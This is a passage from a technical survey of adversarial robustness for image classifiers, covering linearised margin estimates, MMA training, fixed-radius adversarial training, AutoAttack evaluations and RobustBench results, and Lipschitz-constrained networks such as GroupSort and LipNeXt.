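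### When the estimate exceeds the distance

Robustness does depend on the accuracy of the estimate. Suppose an image is a single number, currently 0, and changing it to t gives the correct class a lead of

g(t) = 1 − t − 20t².

At t = 0 the lead is 1 and the slope is −1, so the linearised margin is 1. But the curve bends downwards and reaches zero at t = 0.2, so the estimate is five times too large. A Lipschitz certificate accounts for the bend by bounding the slope near the image. Within a distance R, the slope is at most 1 + 40R in magnitude, so the certified radius is the smaller of R and 1/(1 + 40R). The best choice of R gives a radius of about 0.146, which is below 0.2.

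Three different curves can put the nearest boundary at the same place and still give very different estimates.

| Lead of the correct class | Slope at the image | Linearised margin | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 8t + 15t² | −8 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| 1 − t − 20t² | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 − 25t² | 0 | infinite | 0.2 |

Training could move a network from the top row to the bottom row by flattening the scores right at the training image. The loss would fall to zero, but the nearest error would be as close as before.

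The number of steps DeepFool takes gives a sense of how far real networks depart from the linear estimate. DeepFool, the attack that Yan and colleagues used, repeats the linear step from each new position until the class changes. It needed one to three steps on small images and three to six on ImageNet, so a single step often stopped short of the boundary.

### An average distance of 100

Elsayed and colleagues report in an appendix that the mean estimated distance to the boundary on CIFAR-10 is about 100 for a margin-trained network and about 70 for one trained with cross-entropy. They state neither the norm nor the pixel scale, and both are needed to interpret these distances.

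If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two CIFAR-10 images are more than √3,072, or 55.4, apart in ℓ2. Any image that the network puts in another class is therefore within 55.4 of the original, so a true margin of 70 or 100 is impossible. Some networks first standardise each image to have mean 0 and variance 1. On that scale two images can be up to 110.9 apart, but only if one is the negative of the other, so an average margin of 100 is still not credible. In ℓ∞ with values from 0 to 255, a margin of 70 would mean that changing every value by up to 70 grey levels never changes an ordinary network's prediction, but a change of a few levels is usually enough.

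The distances are most plausibly ℓ2, measured on pixel values from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 turns the two means into 0.39 and 0.27. The mean of 100 is therefore probably a very small distance, since a change of length 0.39 spread evenly over the image alters each value by 1.8 grey levels. Yan and colleagues found average DeepFool distances of 0.10 to 0.21 for six ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. They do not state their pixel scale either, but if it runs from 0 to 1, a linear estimate of 0.27 is of the right order and somewhat high.

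The ratio between the two networks, about 1.4, does not depend on the pixel scale. But it is weak evidence that the boundary moved, because it compares the same estimate that training had increased. A mean is also a poor summary, since a few images with nearly flat scores can have very large linearised margins.

The threshold γ was much larger still, at 200 or 1,000 on MNIST and between 5,000 and 20,000 on CIFAR-10. If the CIFAR-10 thresholds and the appendix figure use the same units, the average image's margin was at most one-fiftieth of the threshold. The hinge loss would then rarely have reached zero, and training would have kept pushing images away from the boundary even when they were already far from it. In Yan and colleagues' MNIST tests, giving all images equal weight in this way raised the error rate from 1.79% to 2.26%, while concentrating on the images with the smallest margins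 lowered it. A support vector machine concentrates on such images by design, since only the training images nearest the boundary determine its position.

### Attacks that share the estimate's weakness

The fast gradient sign method is a poor test of this defence because both rely on the gradient at the image. For ℓ∞, the shortest step to the linearised boundary is the fast gradient sign step applied to g. If the scores are flat at the image and steep a little further out, the margin estimate is too large and the attack may step in a useless direction, so the network looks robust by both measures. Iterating the attack helps because it recomputes the gradient at each step, but a few steps from one starting point can still miss an error.

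In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens, Krishnan and colleagues (2019) proved that the change in a network's loss within a ball is at most the change that the gradient predicts plus the largest error of that prediction anywhere in the ball. A linearised margin uses the gradient but ignores this error. On CIFAR-10, within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the error was around 10 for networks trained against attacks of one or two steps, and around 0.1 for those trained against four or more.

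The choice of attack also changed the measured accuracy. One of Qin and colleagues' adversarially trained networks kept 56.76% accuracy under a 20-step sign attack, which they labelled weak, and 48.79% under their strongest attack. This network was already fairly well defended, yet the difference was 8 points, compared with Elsayed and colleagues' gains of about 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on ImageNet. A NeurIPS reviewer noted in 2018 that Elsayed and colleagues had not tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is harder to resist.

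Results for other networks suggest that a stronger attack might have lowered the measured accuracy substantially. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, attacked an ordinary convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1 and reduced its accuracy to at most 26%. The black-box attack in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment left their cross-entropy network with 67% accuracy. Much of that gap probably comes from the difference in attacks, although the networks also differ.

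Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) tested twelve defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, including two ensembles, against many attacks at once in *MMA Training*. At ε = 24/255, just below 0.1, every classifier's accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing. If Elsayed and colleagues measured ε on the same scale, their 14-point gain was larger than the total accuracy of any of these classifiers and is unlikely to have survived such a test.

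Ding and colleagues judged that methods based on a linear estimate had "not achieved strong robustness so far". They blamed the reliance on local information, which often gives an inaccurate margin. Their criticism also covered Yan and colleagues' method and an earlier one by Matyasko and Chau, *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning* (2017). They were promoting a rival approach, which uses an attack to search for the nearest error, but the evidence on weak attacks supports their criticism.

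### Making the linear region larger

Croce and colleagues kept the linear estimate and tried to make it exact. A ReLU network's linear region around an image ends where some hidden unit switches on or off. The distance to that edge has a similar formula. It is the smallest value, across all hidden units, of the size of the unit's input divided by the dual norm of that input's gradient. If the linearised margin is no larger than this distance, it is the exact input margin. Otherwise, the input margin is only guaranteed to be at least the distance to the edge. The smaller of the two numbers is therefore a valid certificate.

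For ordinary networks, the linear estimate of the margin is almost never exact. It was exact for 0.02% of MNIST test digits on two fully connected networks and for none on a convolutional one. Croce and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the training loss, one on small linearised margins, much like Elsayed and colleagues' loss, and one on small distances to the edge of the linear region. With both penalties, a fully connected network for German traffic signs had an exact margin for 99.97% of test images, but the share for convolutional networks stayed at or near zero.

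They also trained networks with the margin penalty alone, the closest thing to a re-test of Elsayed and colleagues' idea. The table gives average ℓ2 distances over 1,000 test images. The certified radii come from a separate, stronger proof method, and the attack is Carlini–Wagner. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes.

| Images and hidden layers | Certified radius, margin penalty alone | Certified radius, both penalties | Attack distance, margin penalty alone | Attack distance, both penalties |
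|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 1.62 | 1.48 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 1.18 |

The second penalty raised the certified radius in every row. On traffic signs the attack distance also increased, so the true margin probably grew. On MNIST the attack distance stayed the same or fell, which suggests that the networks became easier to certify but no more robust.

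The CIFAR-10 results show the same pattern. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 (25.5/255), a small convolutional network trained with both penalties had 59.1% ordinary accuracy, 49.4% accuracy under attack and 42.9% certified robust accuracy. With ordinary training, the same network had 76.7% ordinary accuracy and slightly higher accuracy under attack, at 52.8%, but its certified robust accuracy was 0%.

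## Widening the margin by searching for the nearest error: Ding et al.

Elsayed and colleagues estimated the distance to the boundary from the slope at the image, so curvature in the scores could make the estimate far too large. Ding and colleagues searched for the nearest error instead. Their method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, attacks each training image until it finds an error, then changes the network to move that error further away. Curvature does not distort the distance in the same way, because the network does misclassify the point found, but the search can miss a closer error.

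### One training step

The method is built around the shortest successful perturbation, δ*, which is the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. The length of δ* is the input margin. For each batch of training images, MMA training does the following:

1. The network classifies the batch. A misclassified image has a margin of zero, and the method simply trains the network to classify it correctly.
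2. For each correctly classified image, projected gradient descent looks for an error within a starting radius. After the first pass through the data, this radius is the margin found for the same image on the previous pass.
3. A bisection search follows the straight line from the image through the point where the attack ended. If the attack succeeded, the search looks for the crossing between the image and that point. If it failed, the search looks further out. Ten halvings narrow the interval about a thousandfold.
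4. The weight update lowers the network's loss at the crossing.

Training on the gap between the correct class's score and its closest rival's was unstable because the closest rival can change suddenly, so Ding et al. used a smooth substitute that combines all the rivals' scores. It reaches zero when the network's probability for the correct class falls to 50%. With ten classes, this can happen before any single rival overtakes the correct class, which makes the search's definition of the boundary slightly cautious.

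### Why lowering the loss moves the boundary

Let L be the best rival's score minus the correct class's score, so that L is negative while the network is right and zero at the boundary. The margin d is the length of the shortest change that brings L to zero. A change in the network's weights, θ, also changes which perturbation is the shortest, so it is not obvious how d depends on θ. Ding and colleagues proved that, if L and the norm are smooth and δ* is unique, the dependence is simple. For the ℓ2 distance,

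∇_θ d = −(1/s) · ∇_θ L(x + δ*),

where s is the steepness of L at x + δ*, measured in pixel space. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, but the algorithm correctly lowers the loss.) The gradient of the margin is thus proportional to the gradient of the loss at a single point, and there is no need to differentiate through the search.

The one-dimensional example from the previous section shows why. The lead of the correct class was 1 − t − 20t², which reaches zero at t = 0.2 with a slope of −9. If an update raises the lead near that point by 0.09, the zero moves out by about 0.09/9 = 0.01, to 0.21. The linearised margin at this image was 1, so a linear method with a threshold below 1 would not have tried to widen it.

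For ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ distance, which are not smooth, Ding and colleagues proved the weaker result that some change to the weights lowers the loss at δ* and thereby increases the margin.

The algorithm omits the factor 1/s. Each image's update still points in the right direction, but images with a steep boundary get more weight than they would in the true gradient of the average margin. More seriously, the theorem applies only to the nearest error. If the search returns a more distant one, the update pushes that error away and may not move the nearest one.

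### The hinge threshold and the clean loss

For a correctly classified image, MMA training reduces a hinge like the one in Elsayed and colleagues' loss, but with the margin d that the search measured:

max(0, d_max − d),

where d_max is the threshold. A support vector machine maximises the smallest margin in the training set, whereas MMA training maximises the average, with each margin capped at d_max. Ding and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ thresholds of 12/255, 20/255 and 32/255, and called them MMA-12, MMA-20 and MMA-32.

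Training on the crossing points alone made the loss very flat around the images, so the attack had little slope to follow. Ding and colleagues therefore added the ordinary loss on the unaltered images, called the "clean loss", and weighted it one third, with two thirds for the margin part. The clean loss adds slope around the images, which helps the attack find errors.

At a threshold of 32/255, ordinary accuracy fell from 86.11% to 84.36%, while average accuracy under attack, over eight radii, rose from 21.14% to 22.51%. Extra training on unaltered images might be expected to have the opposite effect. Ding and colleagues attribute the result to a stronger attack during training, which puts more emphasis on robustness. The gain was small, and in a second run with a different random seed, the average again rose slightly but accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.12% to 45.95%.

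### What a fixed radius does to the margin

Standard adversarial training uses the same radius ε for every image and minimises the worst loss inside the ball. Ding and colleagues worked out what this does to the margin. Let ρ be the worst loss in the ball before an update, and let D be the shortest distance at which the loss reaches ρ. If the update lowers the worst loss, D cannot shrink. What this means for the margin depends on ε:

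- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero and D is the margin itself, so the margin cannot shrink.
- If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ is negative and the loss reaches it before the boundary. D is then a lower bound on the margin, and training raises that bound.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ is positive and the loss reaches it only beyond the boundary. D is then an upper bound, and raising an upper bound need not raise the margin.

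In the last case the margin can even shrink. For the same curve, 1 − t − 20t², trained at ε = 0.3, the worst lead in the ball is −1.1, at t = 0.3. If an update turns the curve into the straight line 1 − 6t, the lead at 0.3 improves to −0.8, so the update is a success by the measure that adversarial training uses. D also grows from 0.3 to 0.35, but the boundary moves closer to the image, from 0.2 to 0.167.

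The proof uses the score-gap loss, and the result holds approximately for the cross-entropy loss that people use in practice. For large radii, the result suggests starting with a small ε and increasing it, so that ε stays below the margins already achieved for as long as possible.

### The collapse at 24/255

Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training the same 28-layer wide residual network with different methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent on unaltered test images and under attack at four ℓ∞ radii.

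| Training | Unaltered | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed ε = 8/255 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 | 1.56 | 0.22 |
| Fixed ε = 16/255 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 7.01 | 1.54 |
| Fixed ε = 24/255 | 10.90 | 10.34 | 10.00 | 9.69 | 8.68 |
| ε growing to 24/255 | 58.36 | 41.13 | 23.76 | 9.66 | 3.11 |
| MMA-32 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 | 4.77 | 0.81 |

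With ε fixed at 24/255, training collapsed and the network classified unaltered images barely better than chance. At 28/255 and 32/255, the networks scored exactly 10.00% at every radius, the same score as a network that gives every image the same label. When ε instead grew steadily from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 passes through the data, accuracy on unaltered images reached 58.36%.

This fits the theory, but the theory does not predict the radius at which training collapses. The ordinary network had 0% accuracy even at 4/255, so margins near the start of training are probably far smaller than 16/255 or 20/255. Yet training with the radius fixed at those values succeeded, with ordinary accuracies of 68.86% and 61.06%. The theorem shows that a large radius removes the guarantee, but something else must determine when training fails.

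Growing ε made almost no difference to accuracy at 24/255, where the collapsed network scored 9.69% and the repaired one 9.66%. It helped at smaller radii. At 32/255 the collapsed network did better than every other network in the table, because its nearly constant answer was hard to change.

### What the adaptive radius gained

MMA-32 had almost the same ordinary accuracy as the network trained at a fixed 8/255. It did slightly better under attack at 8/255 and clearly better at 16/255, where it scored 18.91% compared with 12.33%. Fixed-radius training exceeded 18.91% only by giving up about 15 points of ordinary accuracy.

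MMA training was also much less sensitive to its threshold. Raising it from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered ordinary accuracy only from 88.59% to 84.36%, although a radius of 32/255 was far beyond what the network could achieve. When the search finds that an image's margin is small, the method trains at that distance instead of at the full threshold.

Other methods sometimes matched or beat MMA training. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that separates the loss for accuracy from the loss for robustness, had ordinary accuracy similar to MMA-32's, at 84.92%. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 52.92%, well above MMA-32's, though it used a larger network. At 16/255, its accuracy was 18.23%, slightly below MMA-32's. On MNIST, increasing ε for all images together worked as well as adapting it to each image. At a radius of 0.4, the network trained with ε increasing to 0.45 had 87.28% accuracy, while two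 MMA runs had about 85%.

### Margins in ℓ2

Ding and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images during training to see whether individual margins grew. They compared MMA training at a threshold of 3.0 with adversarial training at a fixed ε of 2.5, and measured each margin with a 1,000-step attack that looks for a short perturbation. At the end of training, 20.4% of the images had a margin below 0.05 under MMA training, compared with 37.8% under adversarial training. They concluded that training with a fixed ε widens margins that are already large and neglects the difficult images.

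Most of these small margins are probably zero because the network misclassifies the image. The two networks' error rates on test images were about 18% and 35%, close to the shares of training images with tiny margins. The comparison therefore mostly shows that a fixed radius of 2.5 greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. A smaller fixed radius is a fairer comparison, and a separate measurement using the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 test images includes one.

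| Training | Accuracy | Lower quartile | Median distance | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Fixed ε = 1.0 | 83.8% | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| Fixed ε = 2.5 | 65.2% | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.19 |
| MMA, threshold 2.0 | 84.2% | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 | 1.03 |
| MMA, threshold 3.0 | 81.2% | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 | 1.09 |

Ding and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary adversarial training with a well-chosen radius gave nearly the same distances as MMA training. The practical advantage of MMA training is that it doesn't require finding that radius first. The network trained at 2.5 had the largest mean distance but misclassified a third of the images. A network can therefore have a high average margin even when many images have no margin at all.

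Both methods increased the median distance from 0.08 to about 0.9. A change of length 0.92 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each pixel value by about 4 grey levels. An attack found these distances, so they are upper bounds on the true margins and do not certify robustness.

### Under a stronger attack

Ding and colleagues tested their networks thoroughly by the standards of the time. For CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, they attacked each network from ten random starting points and also tried the perturbations made for 31 other networks. An image counted as robust only if all 320 attempts failed. Even so, a stronger test later gave a lower robust accuracy.

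Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. They identified two weaknesses in ordinary projected gradient descent: it takes steps of a fixed size, which may not suit the network, and it usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the network is very confident. Multiplying all the scores by a large number can therefore make the attack fail without moving the decision boundary. One of the four attacks avoids both problems by adjusting its step size and dividing the score gap by another difference between scores, so the scale cancels. It also targets each wrong class in turn.

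Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For MMA-32 at 8/255, accuracy fell from 47.18% to 41.44%. Targeting specific classes accounted for most of the drop. The same scale-free attack left accuracy at 50.26% when it targeted whichever wrong class was closest, and at 41.74% when it targeted nine wrong classes separately.

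The new figure also reversed a comparison with a 2018 adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues. MMA-32 was 2.5 points ahead of that network in Ding and colleagues' tests, but 2.6 points behind it under AutoAttack, where Madry and colleagues' network scored 44.04%. Madry and colleagues' network also had higher ordinary accuracy. The result removes the evidence that MMA training was better, but it does not show that fixed-radius training is better on equal terms, because Madry and colleagues' network is larger.

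In Ding and colleagues' tests, direct attacks on MMA-32 missed errors that attacks made for other networks found. Adding these transferred attacks lowered MMA-32's accuracy by 3.02 points at 8/255 and by 11 points at 16/255, from 30.01% to 18.91%. For the network trained at a fixed 8/255, they lowered accuracy at that radius by only 0.02 points. MMA training relies on a direct search of only ten steps, so it probably overestimated many margins and left the nearest errors uncorrected. Ding and colleagues doubted that misleading gradients were the cause, because an attack that uses no gradients found nothing new, but they ran it on only 100 test images.

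The ℓ2 results support this reading. For the MMA network with an ℓ2 threshold of 1.0, transferred attacks lowered accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by only 0.01 percentage points. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.09%, compared with the 66.18% that Ding and colleagues had reported. The method's weakness is therefore the reliability of its search for the nearest error, rather than the idea of training there. That reliability varied with the norm and the threshold.

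### Robust accuracy since then

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack or any stronger attack known to work on them. In April 2026, MMA-32 ranked 84th of the 98 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. The top network had 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study published in July, reported that the list still held 98 defended networks, none of them published after 2024.

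Bunzel names a different leader, a network called MeanSparse, which scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. RobustBench places it second because an attack adapted to its unusual extra component reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Wu, Song and colleagues report a higher figure than RobustBench's leader in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which is not on the list. Their network scores 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images.

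Most of the progress since MMA training has come from more data and larger networks, still using adversarial training. Ding and colleagues trained on 45,000 photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) also used 300 million synthetic images to train the RobustBench leader, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

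Some of the remaining error may come from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%. The team judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed their original class, and some clearly showed another. Excluding all 727 would bring the network's accuracy to 79.49%. There were only three raters, all with a stake in the result, and the images came from attacks on an unusually robust network. Still, the study suggests that for some CIFAR-10 photographs, a ball of 8/255 is already too large for one label to be right throughout.

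Defended networks are also still less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared those in this list with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design, and found that the defended ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate. For MMA-32 the difference was 10.6 points.

Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. RobustBench also reports a proved lower bound for one network, ranked 92nd, which classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. At 8/255, the network's accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack and provably at least 32.24%.

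## From loose Lipschitz bounds to networks with a known constant

Margin losses can move a decision boundary and attacks can search for it, but neither proves that an image is a safe distance from it. A proof requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the layers' bounds takes little computation, but the product is often far too large, as it was for AlexNet. Researchers have since built networks for which the product is accurate.

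### Why the product is too large

A network with two hidden ReLU units that computes |x| for a single number x is enough to show the problem. One unit receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. Since |x| never changes faster than x, the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

The layer bounds multiply to 2. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long as x. The second layer adds two numbers, which can also stretch lengths by √2, but only if the two numbers are equal. ReLU always sets at least one of them to zero, so they are equal only when both are zero. The product therefore covers a case that the network cannot produce, in which both layers stretch by √2 at once.

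Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that for the ℓ∞ distance, the layer norms of any ReLU network that computes |x| must multiply to at least 2. Their proof adds up every change in the output's slope along a straight line through the input space, plus the size of the slope at each far end. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and each end contributes 1, so the total is 4. If a ReLU network's layer norms multiply to k, this total can be at most 2k, so k must be at least 2. The bound gets looser the more a function bends. A zigzag that alternates between slopes of 1 and −1 and turns nine times has a total of 20, so the product must be at least 10, although the true constant is still 1.

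Penalising the product during training therefore also restricts what the network can learn. Huster and colleagues saw signs of this on MNIST. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified region, but heavier penalties lowered ordinary accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the region. The certificates were about as good on test images as on training images, which suggests the networks were too constrained to fit the data rather than overfitted. A bound that treats two layers jointly gives the correct constant for |x|, but it too becomes very loose for functions that oscillate.

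### Global and local constants

A certificate's Lipschitz constant only has to hold inside the ball around the image. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used this to prove what they described as the first formal robustness guarantees for individual images. Their bound divides the predicted class's lead over a rival by the steepest slope of that lead near the image. They also proposed penalising such slopes during training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends the guarantee to ReLU networks, whose slope changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on or off.

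Computing a network's exact global Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope, is NP-hard, and exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Upper bounds on the local constant take less computation, but Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that these are often still slow to compute and may require activations with a limited range during training. A program must also compute a local bound separately for each image, whereas one global bound works for all images and radii. Hu and colleagues add that a network trained for certification with a global bound has the same potential as one that uses local bounds.

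In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2020) questioned whether layer norms matter at all. They proved that every layer of a ReLU network can have an arbitrarily large norm while the network's Lipschitz constant is 0. For example, if one unit's output is never negative and the next unit multiplies it by −1,000 before applying ReLU, the result is always zero. They also proved that if the classes are far enough apart, a perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant, because its scores may be steep in regions that contain no images.

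Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. Adversarially trained networks had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks. Regularising the norms of ordinary networks had mixed effects. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, an unregularised ResNet-18 had 37.0% accuracy. The strongest penalty on the layers' ℓ∞ norms lowered this to 20.0%, while a moderate cap on singular values raised it to 43.2%. At 4/255, all the regularised networks had almost no accuracy.

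These results show that a network can be robust without small layer norms, but they don't help prove that it is, because a certificate based on the product of the norms still fails when the norms are large. Liang and Huang also attacked the 1-Lipschitz network by Li and colleagues at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and found 8.4% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained network of the time. This is a harsh test, because that ℓ∞ ball extends far beyond the ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 for which Li and colleagues had certified their network.

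### Layers that preserve length

The product is exact when every layer preserves every length. A square matrix W does this if it is orthogonal, meaning WᵀW is the identity matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects the space, so the distance between any two points stays the same. Multiplying orthogonal matrices gives another orthogonal matrix. Since no direction stretches more than any other, it no longer matters whether one layer's most-stretched direction lines up with the next layer's.

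Dividing an ordinary matrix by its largest singular value also makes it 1-Lipschitz, but the matrix may then shrink vectors in other directions. If this happens in layer after layer, the score changes much more slowly than the 1-Lipschitz bound allows. The certificate is calculated from the maximum rate, so it becomes much smaller than the true margin.

ReLU causes the same loss even between orthogonal layers. Backpropagation measures how steeply the score changes with the pixels by passing a gradient backwards through the network. An orthogonal layer preserves the gradient's length, but ReLU sets the entries for inactive units to zero. If those entries hold half of the gradient's squared length at each layer, its length shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer, to 1/32 of the original after ten layers.

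*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proposes an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into small groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only changes the order of the values, so it keeps the gradient's length. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and replaces each pair with its maximum and minimum. In the |x| example, let the first layer produce (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin sorts this pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both layers now have norm 1, so the product of their norms equals the true Lipschitz constant.

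Taking absolute values also keeps the gradient's length, since it only flips signs, and when combined with rotations it can do everything that MaxMin does. For example, rotating the pair (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives its difference and its sum, each divided by √2, or (−2/√2, 4/√2). Taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back gives the sorted pair, (3, 1). The operation folds the space along a plane, like a sheet of paper. Nothing stretches, but points on opposite sides of the fold can land close together.

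*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) compares ReLU and GroupSort networks under norm constraints in small regression experiments. The ReLU networks had Lipschitz constants far below the permitted value of 1 and predicted less accurately.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that GroupSort networks with suitable norm constraints can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses ℓ∞ geometry and does not transfer immediately to ℓ2. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for ReLU networks with residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. For example, adding 2·ReLU(−x) to x gives |x|. Brau and colleagues know of no such theorem for functions with several outputs, such as class scores.

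A residual layer adds a correction to its input. If the correction has Lipschitz constant K, the simple bound for the whole layer is 1 + K. In this example the bound is 3, although the true constant is 1. Hu and colleagues argue that the simple bound is also loose for ordinary residual networks, because the input and the correction rarely point in the same direction. In their design, the correction is a convolution with no activation inside it, so the sum of input and correction is a single convolution whose norm an algorithm can estimate directly.

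### How LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal

An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to W, and the sum is generally no longer orthogonal. Adding a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity keeps W only approximately orthogonal. An exact method is to train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute W from it, for instance as exp(θ − θᵀ). The matrix θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign, and the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, such a matrix is determined by a single number a, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a. However, every training step has to compute the exponential and differentiate through it.

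Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, changed the training step instead. They keep only the part of the gradient along which W can move while staying orthogonal. This gives a small skew-symmetric matrix A, and the update multiplies W by exp(A). Because each step turns W by only a small amount, they can replace the exponential with a few terms of its series. When the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05, they use

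exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2.

For a rotation by a small angle a, the approximation stretches vectors by a factor of about 1 + a⁴/8, an excess of at most two parts in ten million at this threshold. These errors could add up over many thousands of steps, so the algorithm resets all of W's singular values to 1 after each pass through the data.

This type of update works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Each position in the picture carries a list of features, one per channel, and a block processes them as follows:

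1. It adds a learned number to each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. It multiplies the features at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts a sixteenth of the channels one place up, and equal shares down, left and right. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The remaining three-quarters of the channels stay where they are.
4. It undoes R, multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix and adds a constant vector.
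5. It takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the features.

After the last block, the network computes the ℓ2 length of each channel across all positions and passes these lengths to the classifier. None of these operations increases the distance between two inputs. The shifts are the only step in a block that moves information between positions. Without them, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also reduced it, to 79.0%, possibly because the network then lost information about where features had been.

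Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that wrap around the image's edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel, the small grid of weights it applies everywhere, has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. It then only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, reverses the sign of every pixel value.

A one-dimensional kernel (a, b, c) shows why. Convolving an image that has a single bright pixel produces a copy of the kernel at that pixel. Two such images with their bright pixels in different places are perpendicular vectors. A linear map that preserves lengths also preserves right angles, so shifted copies of the kernel must be perpendicular. When one copy is shifted by two places, only the end entries overlap, so a·c = 0 and one end must be zero. Shifting the remaining pair by one place shows that another entry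 must be zero. The one remaining entry must be 1 or −1 to preserve length.

This holds only if the kernel is small compared with the picture. On a ring of only three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves every length, because the copies overlap at both ends. The published proof has a gap because it uses only the facts that the entries sum to 1 or −1 and that their squares sum to 1, and this kernel satisfies both conditions with three non-zero entries. The theorem is still true for the small kernels that networks use. Convolutions that combine several channels have more freedom, and LipNeXt gets a similar freedom by surrounding the shifts with orthogonal matrices.

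### Training for a larger score gap

The certified radius can still be small when the Lipschitz constant L is known. When L is 1, the radius is the score gap divided by √2, so training has to produce a gap of about 0.2 to certify a radius of 36/255.

Tsuzuku and colleagues subtracted √2·L·ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy loss. The loss is then low only if the correct class's original score exceeds every other class's score by more than that amount, which is the gap needed to certify a radius of ε. The subtracted amount sets the margin, so increasing it trains the network for a larger certified radius.

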